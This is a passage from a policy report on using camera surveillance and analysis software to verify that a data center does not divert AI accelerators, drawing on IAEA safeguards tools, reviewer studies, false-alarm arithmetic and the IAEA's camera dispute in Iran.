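The program shows the summaries on a grid in chronological order, and the reviewer zooms in on those that look interesting. When zoomed out, each summary is a pattern of red and gray squares that shows where something changed. Zooming in reveals colored traces of the movement, then cutouts of the moving objects, and finally the original images. The program also records which groups of images the reviewer has examined closely, so a supervisor could check for parts that nobody opened.

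The 2011 prototype took several hours to prepare about 16,000 images, which Blunsden and Versino considered too slow for routine use. *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* (Versino, 2014) reports promising results from a later test by IAEA inspectors. After that test, the agency started work on a version for NGSS cameras. *VideoZoom Roadmap* (Ghiringhelli and Versino) proposes a search function that would let an inspector who had found one event find similar ones. In a data center, a reviewer who had found one suspicious repair could use this function to look for more.

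*Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes the successor to GARS, which had become hard to maintain and poorly suited to current needs. The new program, also called NGSR, plays synchronized recordings from several cameras, both old and new models. This would be useful at the example site, where two cameras cover each row. It also has better motion detection and lets inspectors save an unfinished review and return to it. Inspectors who tried it expected it to shorten reviews significantly.

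### A test with three inspectors

Measurements of inspectors at work are scarce. In November 2011, Blunsden and Versino had three inspectors from the European Commission's energy department, which carries out the European Union's nuclear safeguards, use VideoZoom to review images from real nuclear plants. The inspectors first received one to two hours of training. All three reviewed image sets A1 and A4, but only one had time to review the others.

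| Set | Images | Events to find | Changes flagged by the official software | VideoZoom summaries | Review time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20,160 | 34 | 577 | 292 | 39, 49 and 62 |
| A2 | 15,661 | 2 | 179 | 85 | 11 |
| A4 | 16,022 | 1 (planted) | 701 | 450 | 12, 55 and 95 |
| B1 | 16,020 | 62 | 986 | 418 | 54 |
| B2 | 15,446 | 23 | 471 | 233 | 28 |

All three inspectors reviewed A1 accurately. Across the five sets, VideoZoom gave them about half as many items to look at as the official software would have. The time saved is unknown because the inspectors did not review the same images with the official software.

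Blunsden and Versino planted a flask in set A4, copied from another set. They put it where no flask should be, outside the areas that inspectors normally mark, so the official software would never have shown it to them. Two of the inspectors labeled the flask as an anomaly. The third viewed the images containing it in full detail but did not label them. Blunsden and Versino could not explain why. This inspector may have rushed, finishing the set in 12 minutes while the other two took 55 and 95, but may also have noticed the flask and decided that it was not worth reporting.

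Two out of three is 67 percent, but with so few people the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9 to 99 percent. The test was also easier than routine work in one respect, because there was more to find. Blunsden and Versino expect fewer than one image in 10,000 to be relevant in a normal batch, while their five sets contained 122 events in about 83,000 images, or about one for every 700.

### Casks, fuel bundles and trays

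The IAEA often uses cameras to watch for objects that are much easier to notice than a tray. The table uses typical figures for the nuclear items and the earlier assumptions for the tray. The tray's weight is an upper limit, calculated by dividing the 1.36-tonne weight of a full rack by 18.

| | Spent-fuel cask | CANDU fuel bundle | Accelerator tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | several meters tall | 50 cm long, 10 cm across | 80 cm long, 4.4 cm high |
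| Weight | tens of tonnes | about 24 kg | under 76 kg |
| How it moves | by crane, over hours | by machine, behind shielding or under water | by hand, perhaps in 30 seconds |
| How often it moves | a few times a month at a busy plant | about 12 a day at one reactor | at least 450 repairs a year, possibly thousands |
| Appearance | unmistakable | identical except for a small number | identical to other trays and to a good dummy |

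CANDU, a Canadian reactor design that refuels while running, uses thousands of short fuel bundles. This makes it a closer comparison for a data center than a plant that occasionally moves a cask. A reviewer cannot tell from a surveillance image which bundle it shows, and the same is true of a tray of accelerators. Inspectors on site use a special underwater camera to read the number on a bundle in a storage pond.

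The IAEA does not expect its reviewers to follow every fuel bundle by eye. Radiation detectors count the bundles as they leave the reactor, and inspectors can seal stacks of them under water. Reviewers then check the camera recordings for casks that an operator could use to take bundles away. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) singles out the reviews of CANDU casks on their way from ponds to dry storage as a particularly heavy burden for inspectors.

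A data-center verifier can copy part of this arrangement, using seals, attestation and portals in place of a reactor's seals and radiation detectors. But a bundle of spent fuel is too radioactive to carry out by hand, so the operator needs a cask, which the reviewer can look for. A tray of accelerators needs no special container, so the reviewer has to notice a person removing it, which technicians also do for legitimate reasons.

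A verifier could also borrow a method proposed for tracking uranium cylinders at enrichment plants. Curtis and Myjak suggest using cameras to count every cylinder that passes and comparing the total with the flow the operator declared. At the example site, reviewers could count the trays that leave each aisle and those that return every day, and compare both totals with the repair orders. This works even though the trays look alike. Reviewers could tell from the totals if a tray went out and never came back, but not if a dummy came back in its place.

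### How often people miss what they are looking for

Laboratory experiments help explain how a reviewer can overlook something in plain view. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial in equal steps. They had to report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25 percent in each half-hour after that.

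People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Some of these misses were slips that happened because the volunteers had got used to answering "no". Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found that people missed far fewer targets when they could go back and correct an answer.

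Inspectors reviewing images have several advantages over the participants in these experiments. They are trained, can take breaks, and can replay a recording or change a label. They also know the process they are watching, so they can use a missing step to decide where to search again. But a diversion from a data center would be far rarer than one picture in a hundred. A reviewer might work for years without seeing one, and the host would try to make it look like a repair. A miss rate of 30 percent is therefore a reasonable assumption for a calculation, but nobody has measured the rate for this task.

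A verifier could measure how well its reviewers detect diversions by planting false ones in the footage, as Blunsden and Versino did. If it planted one every week or so, reviewers would also find something regularly, which should make them less likely to assume there is nothing to find. The verifier would have to keep the planted images separate from the signed originals, so that nobody later mistook a planted image for evidence against the host.

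### The workload at the example site

With an image every ten seconds, the example site produces 2.42 million images a day. A reviewer who gets through ten images a second needs about 67 hours to review one day's images, so the verifier would need 12 reviewers working 40 hours a week for this site alone. The inspectors in the VideoZoom test averaged only 6.4 images a second, even though the program had already grouped the images. At their pace, a day's images would take 105 hours, and the site would need about 18 reviewers.

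Employing 12 or 18 reviewers would cost little compared with 100,800 accelerators, so salaries alone would not rule out review by eye. But ten such sites would need 120 to 180 reviewers, and the whole IAEA has about 275 inspectors.

The speed of review is a more serious problem than the cost. At ten images a second, one camera's day takes 14 minutes to watch. A 30-second removal appears in three images, so it is on the screen for 0.3 seconds, and a second camera may show it for another 0.3 seconds. If the host puts a dummy in the slot, the rest of the recording looks normal. A reviewer who blinks or glances away could miss the whole event, and reviewers would have 279 other recordings to watch that day.

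Seals reduce the workload enough that one person could manage it. Reviewing the 246,000 images from the sealed arrangement at the same speed takes just under seven hours. About two-thirds of those images come from the 46 times a day that staff open a rack. The reviewer knows when each opening began, which rack was opened and what repair the host declared, and can go through those minutes more slowly. This reduction depends on the seals recording every opening.

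Reviewers also have to keep up with the recordings, since a month's delay could be long enough for a prohibited training run. Nuclear inspectorates have a similar difficulty. *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* notes that a growing number of facilities need analysis in near real time, which is hard to achieve with current methods.

### Reviewing a random share

A verifier with too few reviewers can have them watch a random part of the footage. Let *f* be the share of the footage they watch, *p* the chance that they recognize a diversion when they watch it, and *k* the number of separate diversions. The chance of catching any particular diversion is *fp*. By the same reasoning as for the dummy trays, the probability of catching at least one of several independent diversions is

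1 − (1 − *fp*)^*k*

Suppose the reviewers watch 10 percent of the footage and recognize 70 percent of the diversions in it. They have a 7 percent chance of catching any single diversion. If the host removes one tray on each of 25 occasions, they have an 84 percent chance of catching at least one removal.

| Footage watched | Recognition | 1 diversion | 5 diversions | 25 diversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
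| 10% | 30% | 3% | 14% | 53% |
| 10% | 70% | 7% | 30% | 84% |
| 50% | 70% | 35% | 88% | over 99% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

The host must not know which footage the reviewers will choose. This is easier to arrange than for the tray tests in the first count, because the verifier can choose after the cameras have recorded everything. The verifier can also keep the unwatched footage and watch it later if something else arouses suspicion, such as a missing serial number in the yearly inventory.

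In the formula, the chance of detection depends on the number of removals, not the number of accelerators taken, so a host can lower it by moving a whole rack of 72 accelerators at once. Reviewers who watch 10 percent of the footage and recognize 70 percent of the removals they see would catch this 7 percent of the time. They would probably recognize a rack whenever they saw one, because it is large and takes longer to move, but that would raise the chance only to 10 percent. Six racks would supply the 98 trays that a violator needs. At 70 percent recognition, the reviewers have a 35 percent chance of catching at least one removal if the host takes the racks on six separate nights, but only 7 percent or slightly more if it takes them all in one operation.

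It is hard for the host to get a complete rack past inspectors at the loading dock portal, but it can achieve the same effect by removing the rack's 18 trays one after another. At 30 seconds per tray, this takes nine minutes, so reviewers who watch only selected hours of the recordings will usually see either all 18 removals or none.

The verifier can counter this by selecting individual images instead of whole hours. During those nine minutes, one camera takes 54 images. If the reviewers look at a random tenth of all images, they have a more than 99 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 54. Even for a single 30-second removal, they have a 27 percent chance of seeing at least one of its three images. After spotting a removal, they would view the surrounding footage and look for a repair order.

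The disadvantage is that reviewers have to look at scattered images one at a time, because the images don't play as a film in which movement catches the eye. A tenth of a day's images is about 242,000, which take 67 hours to review at one second each. Watching all of the day's images at ten per second takes just as long.

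## Analyzing the footage automatically

Reviewers can skip most of the images if software reliably picks out the few that matter. Nuclear inspectors have wanted such software for years. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini et al., 2021) reports that inspectors at some facilities spend several working days reviewing one month of recordings. The software may have to detect changes, recognize and count objects, follow an object from one camera to the next, or flag unusual activity. These tasks need different training data, and software that does one well may be useless for another.

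### Detecting a change

The older review programs compare brightness, so a shadow can trigger them as easily as a missing tray. Newer programs compare content, using a neural network already trained on a large collection of photographs. The network converts each picture into a long list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. A much smaller program, called a classifier, then learns to sort these lists into two groups, such as "racks closed" and "someone handling a tray".

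*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind, the Next Generation Model Trainer. It trains a separate classifier for each camera and area of interest because the relevant objects and activities vary widely between facilities. To reduce the labeling, the tool uses active learning, which selects mainly the images that would improve the classifier most, and label propagation, which copies each of the inspector's labels to similar images. Inspectors have to do the labeling themselves because the images are too sensitive to give to contractors (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023, *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review*).

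The example site would need at least 280 classifiers, one per camera. Assuming an inspector spent half an hour on each, the labeling would take 140 hours. The rows look alike, so the verifier could copy a classifier from one row to the next, but it would have to test each copy because reflections and cables differ.

### Recognizing and counting objects

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognizes and gives the box a label and a confidence score. To train it, people draw boxes by hand on example images, and the software adjusts itself until its boxes match theirs. A data-center verifier would need examples of trays, empty slots, carts and people. It could photograph many of these during the first count, when technicians pull out hundreds of trays anyway. *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* proposes reducing the labeling work by combining computer-generated images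 with a small number of real ones.

Thomas and colleagues, a team from the IAEA, Brookhaven National Laboratory and Sandia, tested a detector for spent-fuel casks. They marked the casks in 2,384 images from 23 cameras at five nuclear facilities, then trained the detector, YOLOv3, on about 1,900 of the images and tested it on 475 chosen at random. It achieved a mean average precision of 92.9 percent, and smaller training sets gave nearly as good results. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* reports early success with a second network, which recognized from video clips when a cask entered or left a pool. Both results date from 2021, so they don't show what current software can do.

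#### What the 92.9 percent measures

Mean average precision combines recall, the share of the casks that the software finds, and precision, the share of its boxes that contain a cask. The user can raise one and lower the other by changing the confidence score above which the software reports a box.

Suppose the test images contain 100 casks. With a strict threshold, the software might find 80 of them and draw 2 wrong boxes, for a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 80/82, or 98 percent. With a lenient threshold, it might find 95 and draw 40 wrong boxes. Recall rises to 95 percent, but precision falls to 95/135, or 70 percent. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision, which is 100 percent for a perfect detector. If there are several types of object, the mean average precision is the average of this score over all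 types.

The 92.9 percent figure summarizes performance at all thresholds, while a verifier has to choose one, so it is not the chance of catching a diversion. The team also built its collection around images of casks, so the test is a poor measure of false alarms in an ordinary month, when hardly any images show a cask. The training and test images came from the same collection, and presumably nobody in them was trying to fool the software. Results might be worse with a camera at a new facility or against someone who was trying.

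The chance of catching a removal could also be higher than the score for single images. At the example site, a 30-second removal appears in three images. If the software had an independent 80 percent chance of recognizing the removal in each image, it would flag at least one of the three 99 percent of the time. But the chances are not independent if the technician's back hides the slot in all three.

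#### Counting

To count trays, the software must also recognize duplicates, because both cameras in a row show the same trays. Berkeley Lab (2024) has developed a program that analyzes camera images and locates individual containers of nuclear material in a three-dimensional model. Locating trays is easier, because each one belongs in a fixed slot in a rack. The verifier can enter the position of each slot once, and the software then only has to decide whether the slot is full.

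Even if the software judges 99.9 percent of the slots correctly, a count of 25,200 slots will contain about 25 errors. Taking more images corrects an error caused by a passing shadow, but not one caused by a cable that always hangs in front of the same slot. An inspector would have to look at the slots with persistent errors and record the cause.

Berkeley Lab is also combining its counting software with radiation detectors on inspection robots. In a data center, a robot could read serial numbers up close, replacing the roughly 1,400 fixed cameras otherwise needed to read them, though the labels would be no more trustworthy than before.

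### Following an object between cameras

Within one camera's view, tracking software usually links each object to the nearest similar object in the next image, so it needs frequent images. A technician walking at one meter per second covers 10 meters between images taken 10 seconds apart. That is more than the length of a row, so someone could enter and leave between two images. The tracker would need about one image per second, which the cameras already take when a rack seal triggers them.

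To follow an object from one camera to another, the software has to decide from appearance, place and time whether two images show the same object. Appearance doesn't help with identical trays. The cart is easier to track, especially if the verifier puts a large printed code on every cart and requires staff to use a cart for each tray.

Tracking errors add up along the route. A failed part goes through four handovers between its rack and the exit. If the software links each handover correctly 98 percent of the time, it tracks the part over the whole route in about 92 percent of cases (0.98⁴). With 450 repairs a year, it would lose or confuse about 35 parts, and an inspector would have to find each of them. Training data for tracking is also harder to make than training data for detection, because someone has to mark the same object in every image of a sequence and across all the cameras.

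### Flagging unusual activity

Developers can teach software to recognize suspicious behavior by giving it labeled examples. *A Scalable and Generalized Deep Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Jebur, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for violence and shoplifting. The system was 97.99 percent accurate on violence, with 2,000 clips for training and testing, but only 83.59 percent accurate on shoplifting, with 100. A single classifier for both tasks was 87.25 percent accurate on new footage.

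Shoplifting resembles a diversion more closely, because the thief tries to look like a customer. But the test was easier than a verifier's task. Jebur and colleagues removed some frames from the shoplifting clips because they looked more like normal shopping. At a data center, a diversion may appear only in footage that looks normal. A verifier would also have no recordings of real diversions to learn from, so it would have to stage diversions and record them.

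Software can also learn what is normal and flag everything else. In a common design, a neural network predicts the next image, and a large error counts as unusual. The network trains on recordings of ordinary days, which don't need labels. Thomas and colleagues had started exploring such a network in 2021 and described the early results as promising. But this kind of software would flag the delivery of a new rack, which is unusual but probably innocent, and miss a theft that follows the steps of a repair. A host could even stage thefts that look like repairs while the software is learning, so that it treats them as normal.

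For many suspicious events, simple rules may work better than a model trained to detect unusual activity. The verifier could ask for an alert whenever a tray stays out longer than the repair order allows, a cart turns toward the offices, or someone opens a rack without a repair order. The software then only has to recognize trays, carts and people, and the host can understand why it raised an alert.

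#### Searching footage in words

Another approach uses multimodal models, which convert images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. A reviewer can then type "person carrying a server" and get the images that match best. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a January 2025 workshop, recommends exploring such models to detect unexpected movements because the models can give useful results with few labeled examples. It also warns that models that generate text can produce plausible but false answers.

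Puyleart and colleagues tried tools of this type at a training exercise. The software processed the images overnight, and participants saw the results on the last day. They liked the text search, but that is not evidence of its accuracy. A text search always ranks some images at the top, even if none shows what the reviewer asked for, and it doesn't alert the reviewer to an important image near the bottom. It therefore seems better suited to following up a suspicion than to deciding that a month of footage contains nothing suspicious. Many of these models can also read writing in an image, so a host might try to mislead them with a printed sign.

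### What nuclear inspectorates use now

By 2024, the IAEA had moved from testing a detector on selected images to building it into the inspectors' work. Thomas and colleagues described a system for detecting casks as they move from the ponds of CANDU plants to dry storage. Dedicated servers analyze the images that the cameras transmit. The agency's review program, NGSR, then displays the detected events and fills in part of the inspector's report. In tests, the system detected relevant activity far more accurately than the usual motion detection, but this comparison does not show how many movements both methods missed.

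According to the IAEA's workshop report, AI already makes the review of surveillance footage more effective and efficient, but it cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards system, are introducing the Next Generation Model Trainer at installations across the EU. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* (2026) gives an example in which the tool reduced the events for manual review over six months from 700 to 11. IAEA staff helped develop the tool, and the team validated it at the nuclear inspectorates, but this does not establish that the IAEA uses it routinely.

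A 98 percent reduction is only useful if the 689 discarded events were irrelevant. The Joint Research Centre claims that the tool still finds everything that matters but gives no miss rate. Inspectors could check by reviewing all 689 events. If they found nothing relevant, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 230 such events is relevant. That might be good enough for casks that take hours to move, but at a data center a single discarded event could show the removal of four accelerators.

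### False alarms at the example site

At one image per camera every 10 seconds, the example site produces 2,419,200 images a day. If the software raises one false alert per 100,000 images, reviewers get about 24 false alerts a day. The table shows how the number of false alerts and the time needed to review them grow at higher rates, assuming a reviewer needs five minutes to dismiss each alert.

| False alerts | Per day at the example site | Review time per day |
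|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000,000 images | 2 | 12 minutes |
| 1 per 100,000 images | 24 | 2 hours |
| 1 per 10,000 images | 242 | 20 hours |
| 1 per 1,000 images | 2,419 | 202 hours |
| 1 per 100 images | 24,192 | 2,016 hours |

Software that wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary images would keep about 250 people busy for eight hours a day. Looking at every image at ten per second takes 67 hours, so software with more than about one false alert per 3,000 images would take reviewers more time than checking every image themselves.

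These rates are also hard to verify. Suppose a detector raised no false alerts on 475 ordinary images, the number in the cask test. The true rate could still be as high as 0.63 percent (the 95 percent confidence limit), which would mean about 15,000 false alerts a day. To show that the rate is below one per 100,000, the verifier would need about 300,000 ordinary images without a false alert. The example site produces that many in three hours, but images taken seconds apart are nearly identical, so it would be better to draw the test images from several weeks.

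The software can reduce alerts by requiring a sign of removal in two successive images. If false alerts occurred independently, this would eliminate almost all of them. But a reflection or a half-closed handle may cause the same error in every image, 8,640 times a day on one camera, until someone changes the scene. The software should therefore combine repeated alerts about the same slot into one event. It should not suppress them permanently, or the host could create a harmless false alarm at a slot and remove the tray once the verifier had stopped looking.

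Most alerts would be false even at a site where the host was cheating. At 24 false alerts a day, the software would produce about 8,800 in a year. If the host removed 98 trays during that year and the software flagged every removal, only about one unexplained alert in 90 would come from one of those removals.

### Matching alerts to repairs

Reviewers also spend time on correct alerts, most of which show ordinary maintenance. If staff open 46 racks a day and the software flags every opening, reviewers get 70 alerts, 46 for maintenance and 24 false alarms. The software can compare each alert with the host's repair orders. If the rack and time match, it moves the alert to a list of explained events, which leaves 24 for full review.

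A false alert is unlikely to match a repair by chance. If each opening lasts half an hour, the 46 openings add up to 23 rack-hours a day, out of 33,600 for all 1,400 racks. A false alert at a random place and time would match a repair only 0.07 percent of the time. In practice, many false alerts would come from people working at the racks, so more would match and fewer than 24 might remain unmatched.

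This method's weakness is that the host writes the repair orders. It can file an order for a tray at 1 a.m. and steal the tray at 2 a.m., and the software will list the theft as explained. As with faked failures, 98 false orders would not stand out in the number of repairs, because the standard deviation for 16,800 openings a year is about 130.

The verifier can make false orders less useful by having the software compare more than the rack and the time. Each order could specify the slot, the type of work, the technician and whether the tray will leave the aisle. The software would then flag a tray on a cart if the order was only to replace a cable. The host should also have to file orders before the work starts, or within minutes in an emergency, so that it cannot invent one to account for an alert.

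Inspectors still need attestation to find a dummy that comes back exactly when the order predicts. Suppose they attest a random tenth of the trays that the footage shows leaving their slots and returning. If the host has swapped 98 trays under false orders, the inspectors will almost certainly test at least one of them. The chance is 93 percent for 25 swaps and 41 percent for five.

The verifier can also look for repair orders with no matching alert, which mean either that the work did not take place or that the software missed it. With seal records to confirm each opening, routine repairs give the verifier 46 tests of its software every day. If the software misses one opening in 50, this will be obvious within weeks. However, these tests only measure how well the software detects staff who are not hiding anything.

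### How software affects the reviewer

People who work with software may stop searching carefully. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues at Sandia studied this with simulated software, to control its errors, in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024). Online participants looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes with an off-center crossbar. Each person saw 120 images of ten shapes, and 60 percent of the images contained a T.

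Without help, 37 participants judged 80.2 percent of the images correctly and found about 74 percent of the Ts. In the second experiment, 208 participants saw a blue box around the shape the software had supposedly identified as a T. The software was right 50 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the group, and participants were warned that it could be wrong. The more accurate the software was, the better the participants did overall.

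But participants did poorly when the software missed a T, either by drawing no box or by drawing it around the wrong shape. In every group, they were right about fewer than 70 percent of these images. When there was no box, they were less likely to find the T than people without software. False alarms were much easier to recognize, because they only had to look inside the box. Even so, they recognized significantly fewer false alarms when the software was 95 percent accurate than when it was 50 percent accurate.

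Overconfidence in the software appears to be part of the reason. Among participants whose software was right only half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy correctly judged 67 percent of the images that the software got wrong, compared with 85 percent for those who estimated its accuracy correctly.

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, found that experience may protect reviewers from being misled by software errors. They asked online participants and a small number of nuclear experts to look for cooling towers in photographs, using software that was right 80 percent of the time. When the software was wrong, the online participants did worse than they did without it, but the experts' performance did not suffer. This may be somewhat reassuring for nuclear inspectorates, but a new data-center verifier would have few reviewers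 with long experience of server racks.

Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting software to miss less, even if it produces more false alarms, since people correct false alarms more easily than misses. At the example site, raising the rate from one false alert per 100,000 images to one per 10,000 would increase daily review from two hours to about 20, still far less than the 67 hours needed to view everything. A rate of one per 1,000 would overwhelm the reviewers. Matzen and colleagues cite earlier work in which frequent false alarms slowed people down and made them respond less well to correct alerts.

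The software could also display a confidence rating with each alert. In *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, Jones, Trumbo and colleagues compared accurate, overconfident, underconfident and random ratings with no rating. Random ratings probably made people's performance worse, while the other kinds probably helped them stay accurate over time. Accurate ratings did not seem to help more than overconfident or underconfident ones. A verifier therefore cannot rely on its reviewers to notice that the software's confidence ratings have become too high.

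These experiments probably understate the danger of misses at a data center. The participants saw every image, including those in which the software had missed a T, whereas reviewers who open only the alerts never see a removal that the software missed.

### Who has to trust the software

The verifier fears that the analysis program has a hidden weakness that would let the host remove trays unnoticed, while the host fears that the program could lead to false accusations or leak confidential images. Other parties to the agreement also have to believe the result, although they may never see the footage.

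The host and the verifier could both examine the program and agree on a version. A digital fingerprint of the approved files would let either side confirm that the same version is still running. Each side could also run its own tests, using images the other has not seen. The verifier could stage removals with different people, lighting and methods. If the program detected all of 300 staged removals, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of removals of that kind. The host could test the program on footage of ordinary maintenance and count the false alarms.

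If the verifier gives the host a copy of the program, the host could practice against it by filming thousands of removals in a mock-up of the aisle until it found a posture, cover or type of lighting that the software missed. To reduce this risk, the verifier could let the host's experts study the program only in a supervised room, without taking a copy away. It could also run a second detector of a different design that the host has never tested, and use it only to select images for people to look at, not as evidence.

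#### A random human check

Reviewers should also look at some images that the software has not flagged. A random 1 percent is about 24,000 images a day, which one person can review in under seven hours at one second each. Suppose the host has found a way to hide removals from the software, and a reviewer recognizes 70 percent of the removals in the sample. The chance that the reviewer has caught at least one is 87 percent after 98 removals but only 10 percent after five. The check is therefore likely to reveal that the software has stopped working or that the host is evading it repeatedly, but it would probably miss a few isolated thefts.

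#### When the hall changes

The analysis software can become less accurate without any visible fault when the host installs new racks, moves a lamp or replaces the doors. If each camera has its own classifier, the verifier only has to retrain the classifiers for cameras whose view has changed. Refitting one row would affect the two cameras that cover it and perhaps a few others.

The host could exploit such a change, since the software is weakest just after it. The verifier should require notice, review footage from the affected cameras by eye until the new version has passed its tests, and run the old and new versions side by side for a time. The new training images should come from a period when inspectors have verified the trays, so that the software does not learn from footage of a theft. The verifier would also need to repeat the earlier tests, because a version that works better on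 the new racks may work worse on the old ones.

#### Keeping the images on site

The IAEA analyzes transmitted images on its own servers, but a data-center host might not allow its images to leave the building. The verifier could instead put its servers in a sealed cabinet on site. They would have to process 28 images a second, which a few graphics cards can probably manage. Sending out 20 one-megabyte images for each of the 70 daily alerts would total 1.4 gigabytes a day, compared with 2.4 terabytes for all the images. The host and the verifier could agree in advance on what an alert may contain, for example a cropped view of the slot with employees' faces blurred.

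The cabinet would then need the same protection as the cameras, because someone who changed the software inside it could suppress alerts. The random human check would have to happen on site or through a connection that shows images without copying them. The verifier would also want the cabinet to keep the full recordings, encrypted, so that it could analyze them again with better software. Keeping 90 days of images would take about 220 terabytes. If the host insisted on deleting them earlier, any removal of accelerators that the software missed would soon be impossible to find.

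## Handling blind spots and lost footage

Even with good cameras and prompt reviewers, a verifier will sometimes lack an image it needs. Its response should depend on why the image is missing, because each cause undermines a different conclusion.

| Cause | Conclusion that fails | Sign | Remedy | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event was never in view | Nothing left the area | Tray counts in neighboring areas disagree | Add a camera or seal the opening | Another opening may exist |
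| The event was in view, but the image is unclear | The tray stayed in its slot | Reviewers disagree about a slot or miss staged removals there | Better light, a second angle or a physical check | A good dummy looks genuine in a sharp image too |
| The camera recorded nothing | Nothing happened during the gap | Missing timestamps or status messages | Backup power and storage, then a recount | Hardware may have left and come back |
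| The recorded scene was false | The image shows the real racks | Another camera or sensor disagrees | Independent checks on the camera and the scene | Real people may be handling dummies |
| A true recording was read too late | The verifier can still act in time | The oldest unreviewed image keeps getting older | A live link and review of the riskiest footage first | Someone may already have used the hardware |

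Blind spots are the hardest gaps to notice because the recordings look complete. Inspectors can search for them by carrying a tray-sized box along every route from the racks to the exits and checking which cameras recorded it. At five minutes per row, the 140 rows of the example site would take about 12 hours. The test covers only the routes inspectors think of, so they should also compare tray counts. If ten trays leave the aisles and nine reach the workshop, one has gone somewhere without a camera.

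Missing recordings are easier to notice but may be common. Suppose each of the 280 cameras fails once in five years and is out for a day. The site then has 56 outages a year, and the row's other camera keeps recording during nearly all of them. If failures were independent, the site would lose both cameras on the same row only about once in 33 years. A double failure therefore deserves an investigation, though a shared cable or a software update could explain it.

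Footage reviewed late is still evidence, but the review may come too late to stop a violation, so the verifier should treat a growing review backlog as a system fault, like a failed camera.

### Synthetic feeds and staged scenes

A recording can be false because the images do not come from the scene, or because the camera has accurately filmed a deception. Avellar and Grunewald propose several safeguards, each supporting a different part of the claim that the recording is true.

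A device certificate ties footage to one camera, so it should expose a feed from any other source as long as the camera's key stays secret. Placing each camera in another's view helps reveal tampering. It also makes a convincing fake harder to produce, because every person and shadow must match across both views of the same aisle.

A verifier can test whether images are live by making unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code during a video walkthrough. With fixed cameras, the verifier could install a small lamp in each aisle and switch it on at random times. If the lamp came on every two hours on average, there would be only a 5 percent chance that no signal occurred while a prepared recording replaced the feed for six hours. The test is weaker against software that can alter images in real time, which might add the light.

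A second kind of sensor, such as the scanner in a laser curtain, helps when cameras have blind spots or lose footage. A fault in shared wiring or software could still affect both systems, so the verifier should keep them as separate as possible.

These safeguards offer little protection against a staged scene made of real objects. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, an authentic camera would have accurately recorded the dummy servers, and a laser scanner would have measured boxes of the right shape. A request to walk to a certain rack would not have helped either if that rack contained a dummy. The verifier needs to open the equipment and use attestation, as in the first count, to expose this deception.

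### The IAEA's cameras in Iran

In Iran, the IAEA dealt with damaged cameras, missing recordings and footage that Iran withheld. The cameras were there under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and additional monitoring. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency continuously monitored the equipment that made rotor tubes and bellows, to check that Iran used it only for permitted activities. In the centrifuges that enrich uranium, the rotor tube is the spinning cylinder, and the bellows are flexible joints between its sections.

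The United States announced its withdrawal from the JCPOA in May 2018. Iran abandoned its commitments in stages from May 2019 and stopped implementing them on February 23, 2021. Under a temporary arrangement, Iran agreed to keep the cameras running and hand over the data at a later, unspecified date, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). The arrangement ended on June 24, 2021, after which the IAEA could no longer service the equipment or replace the storage media.

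The day before, an apparent sabotage attack had hit a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj. Iran blamed Israel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Euronews (2021) reported that the attack destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there and that Iran removed all of them.

Inspectors did not see the cameras until September 4, 73 days after the attack. According to an IAEA report cited by BNN Bloomberg (2021), they found one camera destroyed, another severely damaged and two that appeared intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote that the agency could not recover continuity of knowledge over the activities the cameras had recorded.

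On September 12, Iran agreed to let IAEA inspectors service the agency's equipment in the country and replace the storage media. The recordings would stay in Iran under the seals of both the agency and Iran's atomic energy organization (IAEA, 2021), so neither side could open them alone without leaving a trace. A data-center host might accept a similar arrangement if it didn't want images to leave the building. But this arrangement only protects the recordings from interference, and the verifier learns nothing from them until the host agrees to open them.

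Iran then refused to include Karaj. According to Crisis Group, Iran's representative argued that the site was still under security and judicial investigation, while Grossi called the exclusion contrary to the agreed terms. The agency insisted on replacing the cameras before production of rotor tubes and bellows resumed. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* recounts that Iran turned inspectors away once in September and twice in October. Meanwhile, the workshop was reportedly operating again.

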